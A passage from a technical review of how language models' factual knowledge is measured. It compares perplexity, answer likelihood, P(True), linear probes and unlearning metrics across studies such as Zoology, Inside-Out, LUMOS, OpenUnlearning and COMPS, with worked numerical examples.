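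The tests also differ in difficulty. BEAR only requires a ranking, so even vague knowledge can produce a correct answer. On PopQA, the model has to write the answer, and the models that Gottesman and colleagues trained reached at most about 7.4% overall and 66% on frequent facts. Suppose that a larger model has 20% better odds of answering any question correctly (a made-up figure). The gain in percentage points then depends on where the smaller model started:

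| Smaller model's accuracy | Larger model's accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (like a rare fact on PopQA) | 2.4% | 0.4 |
| 26% (like a rarer fact on BEAR) | 29.7% | 3.7 |
| 60% (like a frequent fact on PopQA) | 64.3% | 4.3 |
| 83% (like a very common fact on BEAR) | 85.4% | 2.4 |

The same improvement would look like a benefit for common facts on PopQA and for rarer facts on BEAR. The 2.4 points in the last row would also be hard to detect. The accuracies in *From Data to Knowledge* imply that only about 240 facts had 1,024 sentences or more, so chance could easily shift a model's score on them by two or three points. The two studies may therefore not disagree about what larger models learn. Running both tests on the same facts and models would show whether they do, as would reporting the log-probability of each answer.

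### Better prediction without more facts

Any ability that helps a model predict a text lowers its perplexity over the whole text, and copying from earlier in the text is one of the most useful. Once an article has mentioned Tim Rice, a model can predict "Rice" after "Tim" without having stored anything about him.

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared transformers with several attention-free models, all trained on the Pile. It examined tokens that complete a pair already seen in the same passage, such as "Rice" in the second "Tim Rice". It excluded pairs that had appeared more than 1,250 times in training, because a model might have memorised those. Tokens completing the remaining pairs made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between the transformers and the attention-free models.

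At about 360 million parameters, the transformer had a perplexity of 9.44 and RWKV, an attention-free design, had 9.79. The transformer did much better on the repeated pairs (1.98 against 3.82), but RWKV did slightly better on all other tokens (10.51 against 10.62). The transformer's lower overall perplexity is therefore no evidence that it had stored more facts. Attention-free models were so poor at copying that a transformer with 70 million parameters did better on the repeated pairs than an attention-free model 20 times its size.

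Many newer models combine attention with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size state forward through the text. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) reports that such hybrids improved on simpler designs by an average of 29.5% in recall but only 7.3% in commonsense reasoning. "Recall" in this literature means finding something in the prompt, not in the parameters. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested which layers do this by letting hybrids read a context, erasing what either the attention layers or the recurrent layers had kept, and then giving them the question. It concludes that the recurrent state does not work as a memory the model can look things up in.

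Copying doesn't explain every advantage one model has over another. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared the Olmo 3 transformer with a closely matched hybrid, both with seven billion parameters. On average, the hybrid gave the right token about 3.9% more probability than the transformer when that token was a content word, such as a noun or main verb, and 2.4% more when it was a function word, such as "the". The advantage almost vanished on long repeated sequences.

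Since names are content words, this pattern could look like better factual knowledge. But the hybrid also did better on artificial texts that introduced two people and later required the right pronoun for one of them, which takes no stored facts. Li and Merrill think the recurrent layers help the model keep track of what a document has said so far. They suggest reporting the loss separately for copied and uncopied tokens. The loss on uncopied tokens would exclude most of the effect of copying, but it would still depend on this kind of tracking. BEAR uses short statements, where copying and tracking can help much less.

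Architecture can also affect memorisation and reasoning to different degrees. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) concludes that adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model improves memorisation more than reasoning. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that such models lose little storage capacity. A mixture-of-experts model could therefore have the same perplexity as an ordinary model while storing more facts and reasoning less well.

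### Accuracy and confidence

Perplexity also mixes accuracy with confidence, as mentioned earlier. Veličković and colleagues separate the two in a simple case with two possible answers, where the model always gives its preferred answer the same probability $c$. If the model is right in a share $a$ of cases, then

$$\ln \text{PPL} = -a \ln c - (1-a) \ln (1-c)$$

Suppose that one model is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident, while another is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident:

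1. For the first model, the right answers contribute 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 nats and the wrong ones 0.1 × 4.61 = 0.461, which makes 0.47.
2. For the second model, the right answers contribute 0.85 × 0.163 = 0.138 nats and the wrong ones 0.15 × 1.90 = 0.285, which makes 0.42.

The second model has the lower perplexity, although it gets more answers wrong. At 99% confidence, the first model would need an accuracy of 91.0% to match that perplexity. If the first model gave the same answers with 90% confidence instead, its log-perplexity would fall to 0.33, a drop larger than the original gap between the two models.

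One remedy is to adjust each model's confidence with a single number, fitted on a separate set of facts, before comparing likelihoods. This doesn't change which answer a model ranks first. It assumes that a model is about equally overconfident on all kinds of facts, which may be wrong for rare ones.

Real models don't have one fixed level of confidence, so Veličković and colleagues also tested a transformer at many points as it trained to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. Questions about obscure people may also differ from most of a model's training data, but this result may not carry over from bit strings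 to facts.

Their theorem is about copying. It covers transformers that predict from left to right, use one of the common ways of encoding position, and always pick the most probable next token. Suppose such a model correctly copies every opening stretch of some endless string of bits, and always gives the right bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is below one half. Then, for any small margin $\epsilon$ and any sufficiently large length, there is another string of that length that the model copies wrongly with a log-perplexity below

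$$-\ln(1-\gamma) + \epsilon$$

The proof changes one bit in a long string. By an earlier result, this change hardly affects the model's predictions when the string is long enough, so the model outputs the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. That mistake adds a limited number of nats to the total loss, which is averaged over the whole string. If the model predicts the original string with certainty, its log-perplexity on the altered string approaches zero as the string gets longer.

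The theorem guarantees only that such strings exist, not that they are common, and copying bits is a different task from recalling a country's capital. Averaging over tokens matters more for measuring knowledge. If the probability of one name in a 1,000-token article falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the article's perplexity rises by only 0.6%. The same mistake would be obvious if perplexity were computed over just the one or two tokens of the answer.

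### Likelihoods that aren't comparable

Some models don't provide an exact probability for a text, and others provide one that later training has changed.

**Masked models** provide only the pseudo-log-likelihood:

$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid \text{all the other tokens})$$

The sum of a masked model's token log-probabilities is not the log-probability of the sentence, because each token helps to predict the others. In "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model uses "pala" to predict "Kam" and then "Kam" to predict "pala". Suppose it gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97. The name then scores −0.05 nats, equivalent to a probability of 95%, although the model may have learned only how to spell Kampala.

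When scoring a token, the usual correction also hides the later tokens of the same word. With "pala" hidden too, "Kam" might have a probability of only 0.30, and Kampala's score would fall to −1.23. If "Entebbe" is a single token with a probability of 0.40, it scores −0.92, so the correction moves it ahead of Kampala. For names of several words, the correction has to hide the later tokens of the whole name, or the model can infer "New" from "York".

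Even when the whole answer is hidden, the number of hidden tokens reveals its length to a masked model. Words shared by the candidate sentences, such as "Uganda", also don't cancel as they do in a causal model, because the masked model predicts them from context that includes the answer. A masked model's perplexity is therefore not comparable with a causal model's. Ranking the answers within each model avoids the worst of this problem, but the two kinds of model still rank answers using different context.

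Diffusion language models usually start from hidden or scrambled text and restore it over many steps. Calculating the exact probability of a sentence would require summing over all the ways to reach it, so researchers generally calculate an upper bound on its negative log-likelihood instead. For example, if a causal model's exact value for a text is 2.0 nats, a diffusion model with a bound of 1.8 predicted the text better. A diffusion model with a bound of 2.2 may have predicted it better or worse, since its true value could be 1.9. Ranking answers by these bounds can also put them in the wrong order, because the bound may be closer to the true value for one answer than for another.

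**Chat models** still give every text an exact probability, but post-training (the further training that turns a base model into an assistant) changes those probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models' confidence matches their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice tasks, and that post-training worsens the match even when accuracy improves.

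A model's calibration, meaning how closely its confidence matches its accuracy, depends partly on the type of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and one trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on which of two answers people prefer was much worse. Imitation training uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs. The loss in preference training doesn't have this property, so it can make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

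Wording can matter more after post-training. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to rephrased questions than the base version, so a comparison with a single template may penalise the chat model.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also points out that chat models often begin with a word such as "Certainly", and that the probabilities of their first tokens are a poor guide to their accuracy. A model that would write "Certainly! The capital of Uganda is Kampala" can give "Kampala" a tiny probability as the first word of its reply. Starting the reply with "The capital of Uganda is" reduces this problem, but it doesn't undo the changes in confidence. It is safer to compare base models with base models. If only chat models are available, a ranking score over several wordings is better evidence than perplexity.

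### How well loss predicts benchmark scores

Despite these problems, models that predict text better usually answer more questions correctly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models with different sizes, tokenisers and training data. They measured bits per character on recent text that the models were unlikely to have been trained on, and gave every model the same amount of context. They included only base models, because post-training adapts a model to questions and answers rather than to arbitrary text.

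Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.951 between bits per character and accuracy on TriviaQA, the benchmark closest to a test of stored facts. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the correlation was −0.890, and it strengthened to −0.930 when they measured bits per character on textbooks instead of web pages. The correlation with knowledge benchmarks was much weaker when they measured bits per character on code. *Information Capacity* (2025) likewise found that a score based on text compression tracked MMLU results much more closely when calculated on English text than on Chinese text or code.

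These correlations are strong partly because the models differ so much. A model with 70 billion parameters usually stores more facts than one with 7 billion, and it is also better at grammar, copying and reasoning, so perplexity and trivia scores improve together. In the knowledge tests, the straight-line prediction was typically off by about two percentage points, which is small compared with the differences among all 31 models but may be as large as the difference between two similar ones. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) found a logarithmic relation for programming rather than a linear one.

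*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) plots loss on general text against loss on correct benchmark answers for more than 6,000 model checkpoints. With the same training data, Llama and Mamba models fell on almost the same curve, and changing the tokeniser usually made little difference. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Two models with the same perplexity but different training texts can therefore have quite different losses on correct answers, so training data is the first thing to match when comparing models.

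Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and go further than the evidence in taking it to mean that, with the same training data, models with the same perplexity have the same abilities. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers, which can fall without any change in accuracy. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on a set of hard science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers still followed the curve. Most of their benchmarks also test common sense or reasoning rather than facts about particular subjects. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) includes TriviaQA and also finds a single curve, but it too scores that benchmark by the likelihood of the answers. Lourie and colleagues also cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

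Perplexity can also fail to track factual knowledge within one model. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) further trained a Llama 2 model on one subject after another and tested its knowledge of artificial intelligence along the way. The model's ranking of correct answers improved or worsened depending on how close the latest subject was to AI, but perplexity did not reliably follow this pattern.

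The correlation between bits per byte and benchmark scores is weak when models differ mainly in their tokenisers. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* examines 85 models with the same layers and training documents but different tokenisers. The correlation was +0.02 for grammar, −0.30 for mathematics, and −0.22 and −0.28 for two programming tests. The models' scores differed by little more than they would between repeated runs, which limits how strong any correlation could be. None of these benchmarks tests factual recall.

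The paper also explains why loss on an answer can change without affecting accuracy. When each listed option has only one wording, the surprisal of the correct answer $a$ after a question $x$ splits into two parts:

$$-\ln p(a \mid x) = -\ln P(\text{any listed option} \mid x) \;-\; \ln P(a \mid \text{one of the listed options}, x)$$

In the earlier made-up example, Kampala has a probability of 0.285, Entebbe 0.40 and Fort Portal 0.20. These add up to 0.885, so the first part of the loss on Kampala, which depends on this total, is 0.12 nats, and the second, which depends on Kampala's share of the total, is 1.13 nats. A model that halved all three probabilities would add 0.69 nats to the first part and rank the cities in the same order. In 49 trained models, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenisers came from the first part, which doesn't affect which option a model ranks first.

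## Checking likelihood against other measures of knowledge

The controls so far all adjust the likelihood of an answer. Researchers can also score the same answers in a different way and see whether the results agree. They can ask the model whether an answer is correct, or train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right. These measures often disagree with likelihood and with each other, and it is not obvious which one to trust. The most informative studies are therefore those where researchers know what the model had a chance to learn.

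### Ranking every answer a model might give

*Inside-Out* compares four scores on the same questions. It defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each made up of one correct and one wrong answer, in which the correct answer scores higher. For a question $q$ with a set $A$ of correct answers and a set $W$ of wrong ones, a scoring method $S$ gives

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, w) \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,w)}{|A| \times |W|}$$

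where $a$ is in $A$ and $w$ is in $W$. Random scores would give a $K$ of about 0.5, and a tie counts as a failure. If "NYC" and "New York City" are both correct, a perfect score requires both names to beat every wrong answer. Because the definition works with any score, it puts an answer's likelihood and its likelihood per token on the same scale as two other scores:

- **P(True):** the probability that the model picks "correct" when it sees the question with a proposed answer and has to choose between "correct" and "incorrect".
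- **Probe:** a linear classifier's estimate that the answer is correct, based on the model's activations after reading the question and the answer.

The researchers tested chat versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with seven to nine billion parameters. They asked each model roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the reference answer if it was missing, as it was for 64% of questions. A separate Qwen model judged which answers were correct.

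The probe had the highest $K$ for every model and every relation. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best of the three scores based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are relative differences, so if the best output-based score ranked half the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean the probe ranked 70% correctly. P(True) beat both likelihood scores in every case. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts.

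A large gap in $K$ did not lead to many more right answers. When the researchers used each score to choose one of the sampled answers, the chosen answer was correct for 23.2% of Gemma's questions using likelihood and 23.7% using the probe. For Llama, which had the smallest gap, the figures were 23.6% and 25.4%. One reason is that $K$ weights all pairs equally, whereas a right answer is chosen only if it scores higher than every wrong one. It also has to be among the samples.

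### The maker of the Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are Gemma's scores for six answers:

| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood | Likelihood per token | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
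| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | **3 of 8** | **2 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. By likelihood, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so three pairs are ranked correctly. Normalising by tokens moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which leaves two. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but it gives every answer a probability below one half, so it would have rejected all six if used as a yes-or-no classifier.

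*Inside-Out* presents this as a case where the model has encoded a fact that it fails to express. But a much simpler rule, preferring answers that share a word with the question, would also get all eight pairs right. The researchers removed questions that contained the full reference answer, but this one contains only part of "Volvo Buses", so it stayed in. Poerner and colleagues had found that such clues were especially common in questions about manufacturers. The example shows how the scores can differ, but not that the probe found a stored fact.

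### Does a probe read knowledge or add it?

The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe learned from 2,000 questions with labelled answers and the other scores had no such training. The probe could have picked up facts from those labels, or general cues that mark right answers. The researchers took several precautions:

1. They kept the test questions out of the probe's training set. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Otherwise the probe could have learned about a couple from one spouse and used it for the other.
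2. They trained the probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly, using one right and one wrong answer to each. With right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others, the probe might have learned which questions the model can answer instead of which answer is right.
3. They took the wrong answers from the model's own output. Invented wrong answers would have been improbable, and the probe might simply have learned to detect low likelihood.

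The researchers did not test how much the last two precautions mattered. Together, the three precautions make it unlikely that the probe scored well by memorising facts or detecting easy questions. It could still have used cues in the wording of the answers, such as the shared word in the Volvo example.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested for such cues in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. When models wrote free-form answers, a classifier using only ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes of the models' activations on new tasks. A text-only classifier trained on the same labels is therefore the natural baseline for any probe, and Villuri and colleagues note that earlier studies omitted it. Their result doesn't show that the *Inside-Out* probe relied on such features. That probe ranked answers to the same question, so features that only indicate a question's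 difficulty would not have helped it.

Villuri and colleagues also asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time. A probe trained on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" achieved 0.89 without any training. "Yes" scored higher than "no" for every conclusion, but usually by more when the conclusion was valid. Moving the threshold for a "yes" therefore raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage in AUC shrank to less than 0.01.

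A model's stated verdict can leave out information that its output probabilities contain. But this can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because $K$ depends only on how answers rank. An equal bias towards calling every answer correct would make all of Gemma's P(True) scores too high without changing their order.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) gives evidence that probes read something specific to the model. It trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. On factual questions where the models disagreed, probes trained on the model's own activations did better. With non-linear probes, this held in all nine combinations of model and dataset. A probe that relied only on the text should have done about as well with any capable model's activations. On mathematics questions, the model's own activations gave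 no consistent advantage. Predicting whether a model will answer correctly is easier than ranking its answers, but the result makes it more plausible that part of the gap in *Inside-Out* is real. It is unclear how large that part is.

### Which errors a contrast cancels

Unlike a probe, the contrast between "true" and "false" prompts described earlier needs no labelled examples. Srey and colleagues, who tested the contrast, explain which errors it removes.

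Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the probabilities that the model gives the claim after the "true" and "false" prompts, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ the correct probabilities among true and false claims. The model's errors, in nats, are $\epsilon_1 = \ln q_1 - \ln p_1$ and $\epsilon_0 = \ln q_0 - \ln p_0$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\ln \frac{q_1}{q_0} = \ln \frac{p_1}{p_0} + (\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_0)$$

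An error that is the same after both prompts, such as one caused by a rare name, cancels out in the contrast. But the word "false" may lead the model to give a well-known myth too much probability, and this error remains because it occurs only after the "false" prompt.

The analysis also limits how far the resulting probabilities can be from the truth. Converting log-odds to a probability shrinks errors at least fourfold, because the curve that relates them never has a slope above 1/4. If both errors have the same average and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and their correlation is $\rho$, then

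$$\text{calibration error} \le \frac{\sigma}{4}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With $\sigma$ at 1 nat, the limit is 0.35 if the errors are unrelated and 0.11 if their correlation is 0.9. This assumes the researcher knows what share of the claims are true. The theory does not determine how strongly the errors correlate in real models.

The results on the 48,680 statements depend on the language and on how the researcher computes P(True). The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

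| Score | English | German | Hindi | Thai | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| P(True), normalised | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Contrast | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Plain P(True) is the probability that the model writes "true" next. The normalised version divides this by the combined probability of "true" and "false", so it does not fall just because the model was likely to write something else. On average, the normalised version did slightly better than the contrast (0.694 against 0.689).

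This explains why the two papers seem to disagree. P(True) beat likelihood everywhere in *Inside-Out*, but did worse than perplexity here in every language. *Inside-Out* calculated P(True) from only the model's two permitted replies, so its score corresponds to the normalised version, which also beats perplexity here in all eight languages.

Normalised P(True) and the contrast perform almost equally overall, but the results differ greatly between settings. For base models, normalised P(True) had an AUC of 0.78 and the contrast 0.74. For instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions), the AUCs were 0.75 and 0.68 when the prompt was plain text. When the prompt used the model's chat format, normalised P(True) fell to 0.55 and the contrast only to 0.65. P(True) depends entirely on the first token of the reply, which is often a poor guide to a chat model's accuracy, as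 mentioned earlier.

Srey and colleagues also measured calibration. The average error was 0.48 for perplexity and 0.12 for the contrast, but this comparison is unfair to perplexity, which is not a probability. The researchers converted it to one by rescaling the values linearly, with the lowest and highest at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that most statements have a perplexity between 10 and 60, but one has 5,000 (made-up numbers). Nearly all of them then fall within 0.01 of the same end, as if the model were almost certain about each one. If half the statements are true, the calibration error is then about 0.5. Fitting a curve to some labelled statements would make the comparison fairer without changing perplexity's ranking much, if at all.

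The contrast's low calibration error is also weak evidence that it measures knowledge. In six of the eight languages, a score based on the probability of the whole statement had a lower error. The contrast had a lower average error because of Hindi and Thai, where it barely distinguished true statements from false ones. When half the statements are true, a score that gives every statement a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it can't show which facts the model knows.

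### When likelihood does better than asking

Two earlier papers found, contrary to *Inside-Out*, that likelihood was usually more reliable than asking the model. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested three Flan-T5 models and three from the GPT-3 family. In one task, the model had to prefer "The archer released the arrow" to "The archer released the interview". The researchers either compared the model's probabilities for the two last words or asked the model which word was more likely to come next. Other tasks tested grammar and the prediction of the last word in a sentence.

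Comparing likelihoods directly nearly always did best. The further a question was from predicting the next word, the less its results agreed with the direct comparison. Asking the model worked better when it saw both sentences of a pair than when it judged each one separately. Judging a single sentence requires a threshold between "yes" and "no", and Villuri and colleagues found that this threshold can be badly misplaced.

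*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the seven-billion-parameter Mistral, Falcon and MPT models. The hardest sentence pairs swapped the roles of two people, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Total log-likelihood was higher for the more plausible sentence in 71% to 82% of these pairs, depending on the model, while people's ratings were higher for it in 95%. Falcon and MPT performed at chance with every prompt that asked them directly about plausibility.

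Mistral was an exception. When the researchers asked the instruction-tuned version which of the two sentences was more plausible, it was right in 84% of cases, compared with 73% by likelihood. Instruction tuning had reduced the accuracy of its likelihoods from 82%. Other prompts gave accuracies as low as 46%, in a format where guessing would score 25%. So prompting can reveal more knowledge than likelihood does, but a poor result may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong prompt.

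In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues tested whether the score should cover the whole sentence. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" makes sense if the girl has dressed up as a canary, but not if she has only been described as cute. The probability of "beak" was higher in the sensible context in 90% to 99% of cases, but the probability of the whole sentence was higher in only 76% to 84%. After "beak", words about birds become more probable in either context, so including the later words dilutes the difference. The same could happen in a test of facts if the sentence continues after the answer.

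These experiments test grammar and everyday plausibility, not facts about particular subjects. Likelihood has an advantage in judging plausibility, because people often write about archers releasing arrows and hardly ever about archers releasing interviews. In Hu and Levy's word-prediction task, the prompts are questions about likelihood itself, so prompting could hardly be expected to do better than measuring it directly.

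### Facts a model did and did not see

Disagreements between scores are easier to settle when researchers know which facts were in the training text. *LUMOS* compares multiple-choice questions based on OLMo 2's training text with questions about events after March 2025, which the models could not have read about. The table shows results in percent for facts from academic papers in the training text and for recent news. Self-checking is how often the model judged its own answers correctly.

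| Model | Facts | Accuracy | Probability per token | Self-checking | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Seen | 75.5 | 63.2 | 28.0 | 80.2 |
| 7 billion | Too recent | 33.9 | 28.2 | 61.3 | 60.9 |
| 13 billion | Seen | 79.8 | 29.7 | 62.5 | 76.2 |
| 13 billion | Too recent | 38.2 | 15.7 | 49.5 | 50.8 |
| 32 billion | Seen | 83.0 | 57.1 | 83.8 | 71.3 |
| 32 billion | Too recent | 43.6 | 30.2 | 54.8 | 50.6 |

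Within each model, the probability per token was about twice as high for seen facts as for recent ones. Comparing absolute probabilities between models is misleading, even though the models come from the same family. The 13-billion-parameter model gave seen facts about the same probability as the smallest model gave to events it could not have read about, yet the larger model answered more of the seen questions correctly than the smallest did.

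The smallest model probably rejected nearly all of its own answers when checking them, unlike the small Qwen model, which always answered yes. That would explain why its self-checking was much worse on facts it had seen. The table gives it 28.0% on those facts and 61.3% on recent ones, close to the 24.5% and 66.1% it would have scored by always calling its answers wrong. Its judgements are therefore little guide to what it had stored.

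The probe's results are also hard to interpret as a measure of how much a model knows. On seen facts, the probe's score fell from 80.2% to 71.3% as the models grew, while accuracy rose. *LUMOS* concludes that models encode rare facts well (84% by the probe) but often fail to express them (54% accuracy). However, telling right answers from wrong ones is a different task from picking one of several options, so part of this gap may come from the tests. The comparison between seen and recent facts is also flawed. *LUMOS* dropped every recent question that any of the models could answer in an open format, so the remaining ones were bound to look harder.

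Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular facts, provides a cleaner test. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on facts about invented authors and another 30 on similar text without those facts. They varied the format within each group, using biographies, questions and paraphrases. They then checked how well each score separated the two groups of models:

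| Score | What it measures | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | Probability of a reworded right answer as a share of its total with a similar wrong answer | 0.95 |
| Membership test based on loss | Whether loss is lower on these facts than on similar ones kept out of training | 0.93 |
| Extraction Strength | How little of the answer the model needs before it can complete the rest exactly | 0.92 |
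| Probability | Probability of the original answer | 0.82 |
| ROUGE | Overlap between the model's written answer and the right one | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 |

The first and last rows use the same reworded right answer. Comparing its probability with that of one wrong answer raises the AUC from 0.71 to 0.95. In a made-up example, a model trained on the facts gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.005. A model that wasn't trained on them, but assigns higher probability to this style of writing, gives both answers 0.03. The second model scores higher on raw probability, but its Truth Ratio is 0.5, against 0.8 for the first. The answers in this dataset are long and descriptive, so style can affect their probability considerably.

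This is unusually direct evidence that comparing likelihoods makes them a better measure of knowledge. But the scores average over 400 questions and separate whole models, so they don't show how reliably a Truth Ratio indicates whether a model knows a particular fact. With 30 models in each group, the differences between the top three scores could also easily be chance.

A score that detects whether a model has learned a fact may not detect whether the model has forgotten it. Dorna and colleagues took models that seemed to have unlearned a set of facts and trained them on those facts again. If the facts were gone, each score should have recovered no faster than in a model that had never seen them. On a scale where 1 means the score recovered no faster, the Truth Ratio was rated 0.43 and paraphrased probability 0.98. Unlearning can evidently lower the Truth Ratio while leaving something behind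 that makes relearning easy. In another test, which rounded the model's parameters to 4 bits each, paraphrased probability did worse, at 0.60 against 0.92 for the Truth Ratio. Extraction Strength had the best overall balance, but it requires the exact wording, so a model that knows the fact in other words could score poorly.

### Why the best score varies

The clearest agreement among the studies is that subtracting something from a raw score improves it. The Truth Ratio outperforms the probability it starts from, normalised P(True) outperforms plain P(True), and Srey and colleagues' contrast outperforms each of the two likelihoods it combines. In each case, the subtraction removes an influence that has little to do with whether the answer is true, such as unusual phrasing or a model's tendency not to reply in the required format.

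Hu and Levy and *Inside-Out* disagree about whether to trust likelihood or the model's own judgement, partly because they mean different things by knowledge. Hu and Levy treat the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence, and its answers to questions as an imperfect performance. *Inside-Out* treats the probability of an answer as a performance too, and locates the knowledge in the model's activations. A model that can't follow instructions will score badly when tested on its own judgement, whatever it has stored, which probably explains the failures of Falcon and MPT. A model that follows instructions well can recognise a right answer that it would seldom write.

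The choice of wrong answers matters just as much. Kauf and colleagues' pairs mostly contain ordinary words, often the same ones in a different order, so word frequency gives neither sentence much of an advantage. *Inside-Out* took its wrong answers from the model's own samples, which favours answers with high likelihood. The researchers added the reference answer when the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Such an answer almost certainly has a probability below 0.005, so likelihood must rank it below any wrong answer that the model gives often, whereas P(True) and the probe can still rank it higher.

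This selection is reasonable for finding out what a model fails to generate, but it makes likelihood look like a worse measure of knowledge than it generally is. On a fixed list of answers, such as the one in BEAR, likelihood would probably come closer to P(True). The selection does not explain why the probe beat P(True), since neither score depends on how often the model generates an answer. The main doubt about that gap is still what the probe learned from its 2,000 labelled questions.

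## Combining the controls on one set of facts

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of 50 capital cities a base model has learned. None of the controls described so far is enough by itself, and some of them interfere with each other. The preparation could go as follows:

1. Choose countries with one undisputed capital, and drop those whose names give it away, as Mexico does for Mexico City.
2. Write several sentences in advance that state the fact in different ways and end with the capital.
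3. List the names that each city goes by.
4. Score every capital after every country, right or wrong, by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens and the full stop.

With 50 countries, this gives 2,500 scores for each wording. A ranking test such as BEAR compares only the scores for one country at a time. Comparing scores across countries as well removes more of the influences unrelated to knowledge.

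### Keeping the answer and changing the subject

Ranking different answers for one subject favours answers with a high base rate. Keeping the answer fixed and changing the subject avoids this. If "Kampala" is more probable after "The capital of Uganda is" than after "The capital of Bhutan is", the reason can't simply be that Kampala is a common or short name, because the name is the same both times.

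*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) used this design to test general knowledge, for example by comparing the probability of "can fly" after "A robin" and after "A penguin". Across 49,280 such pairs, the 22 models tested did well when the two subjects were very different, such as a lion and tea for "is a mammal". Accuracy was up to 25 percentage points lower when the subjects were similar. A model would therefore probably score higher on capitals if the test contrasted Uganda with Bhutan rather than Rwanda.

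This design still does not control for the subject's general effect on which words the model predicts. If a model tends to continue a sentence about Uganda with a city's name and one about Bhutan with a phrase such as "located in", most cities will be more probable after the sentence about Uganda. Adding a second answer that is correct only for the other subject exposes this problem.

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) built a large test this way in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right. "The piano is right of Ali" should be more probable after the left turn, and "The piano is left of Ali" after the right turn. The model earns half a point for each correct comparison, so a model that always favours the same context gets half the marks.

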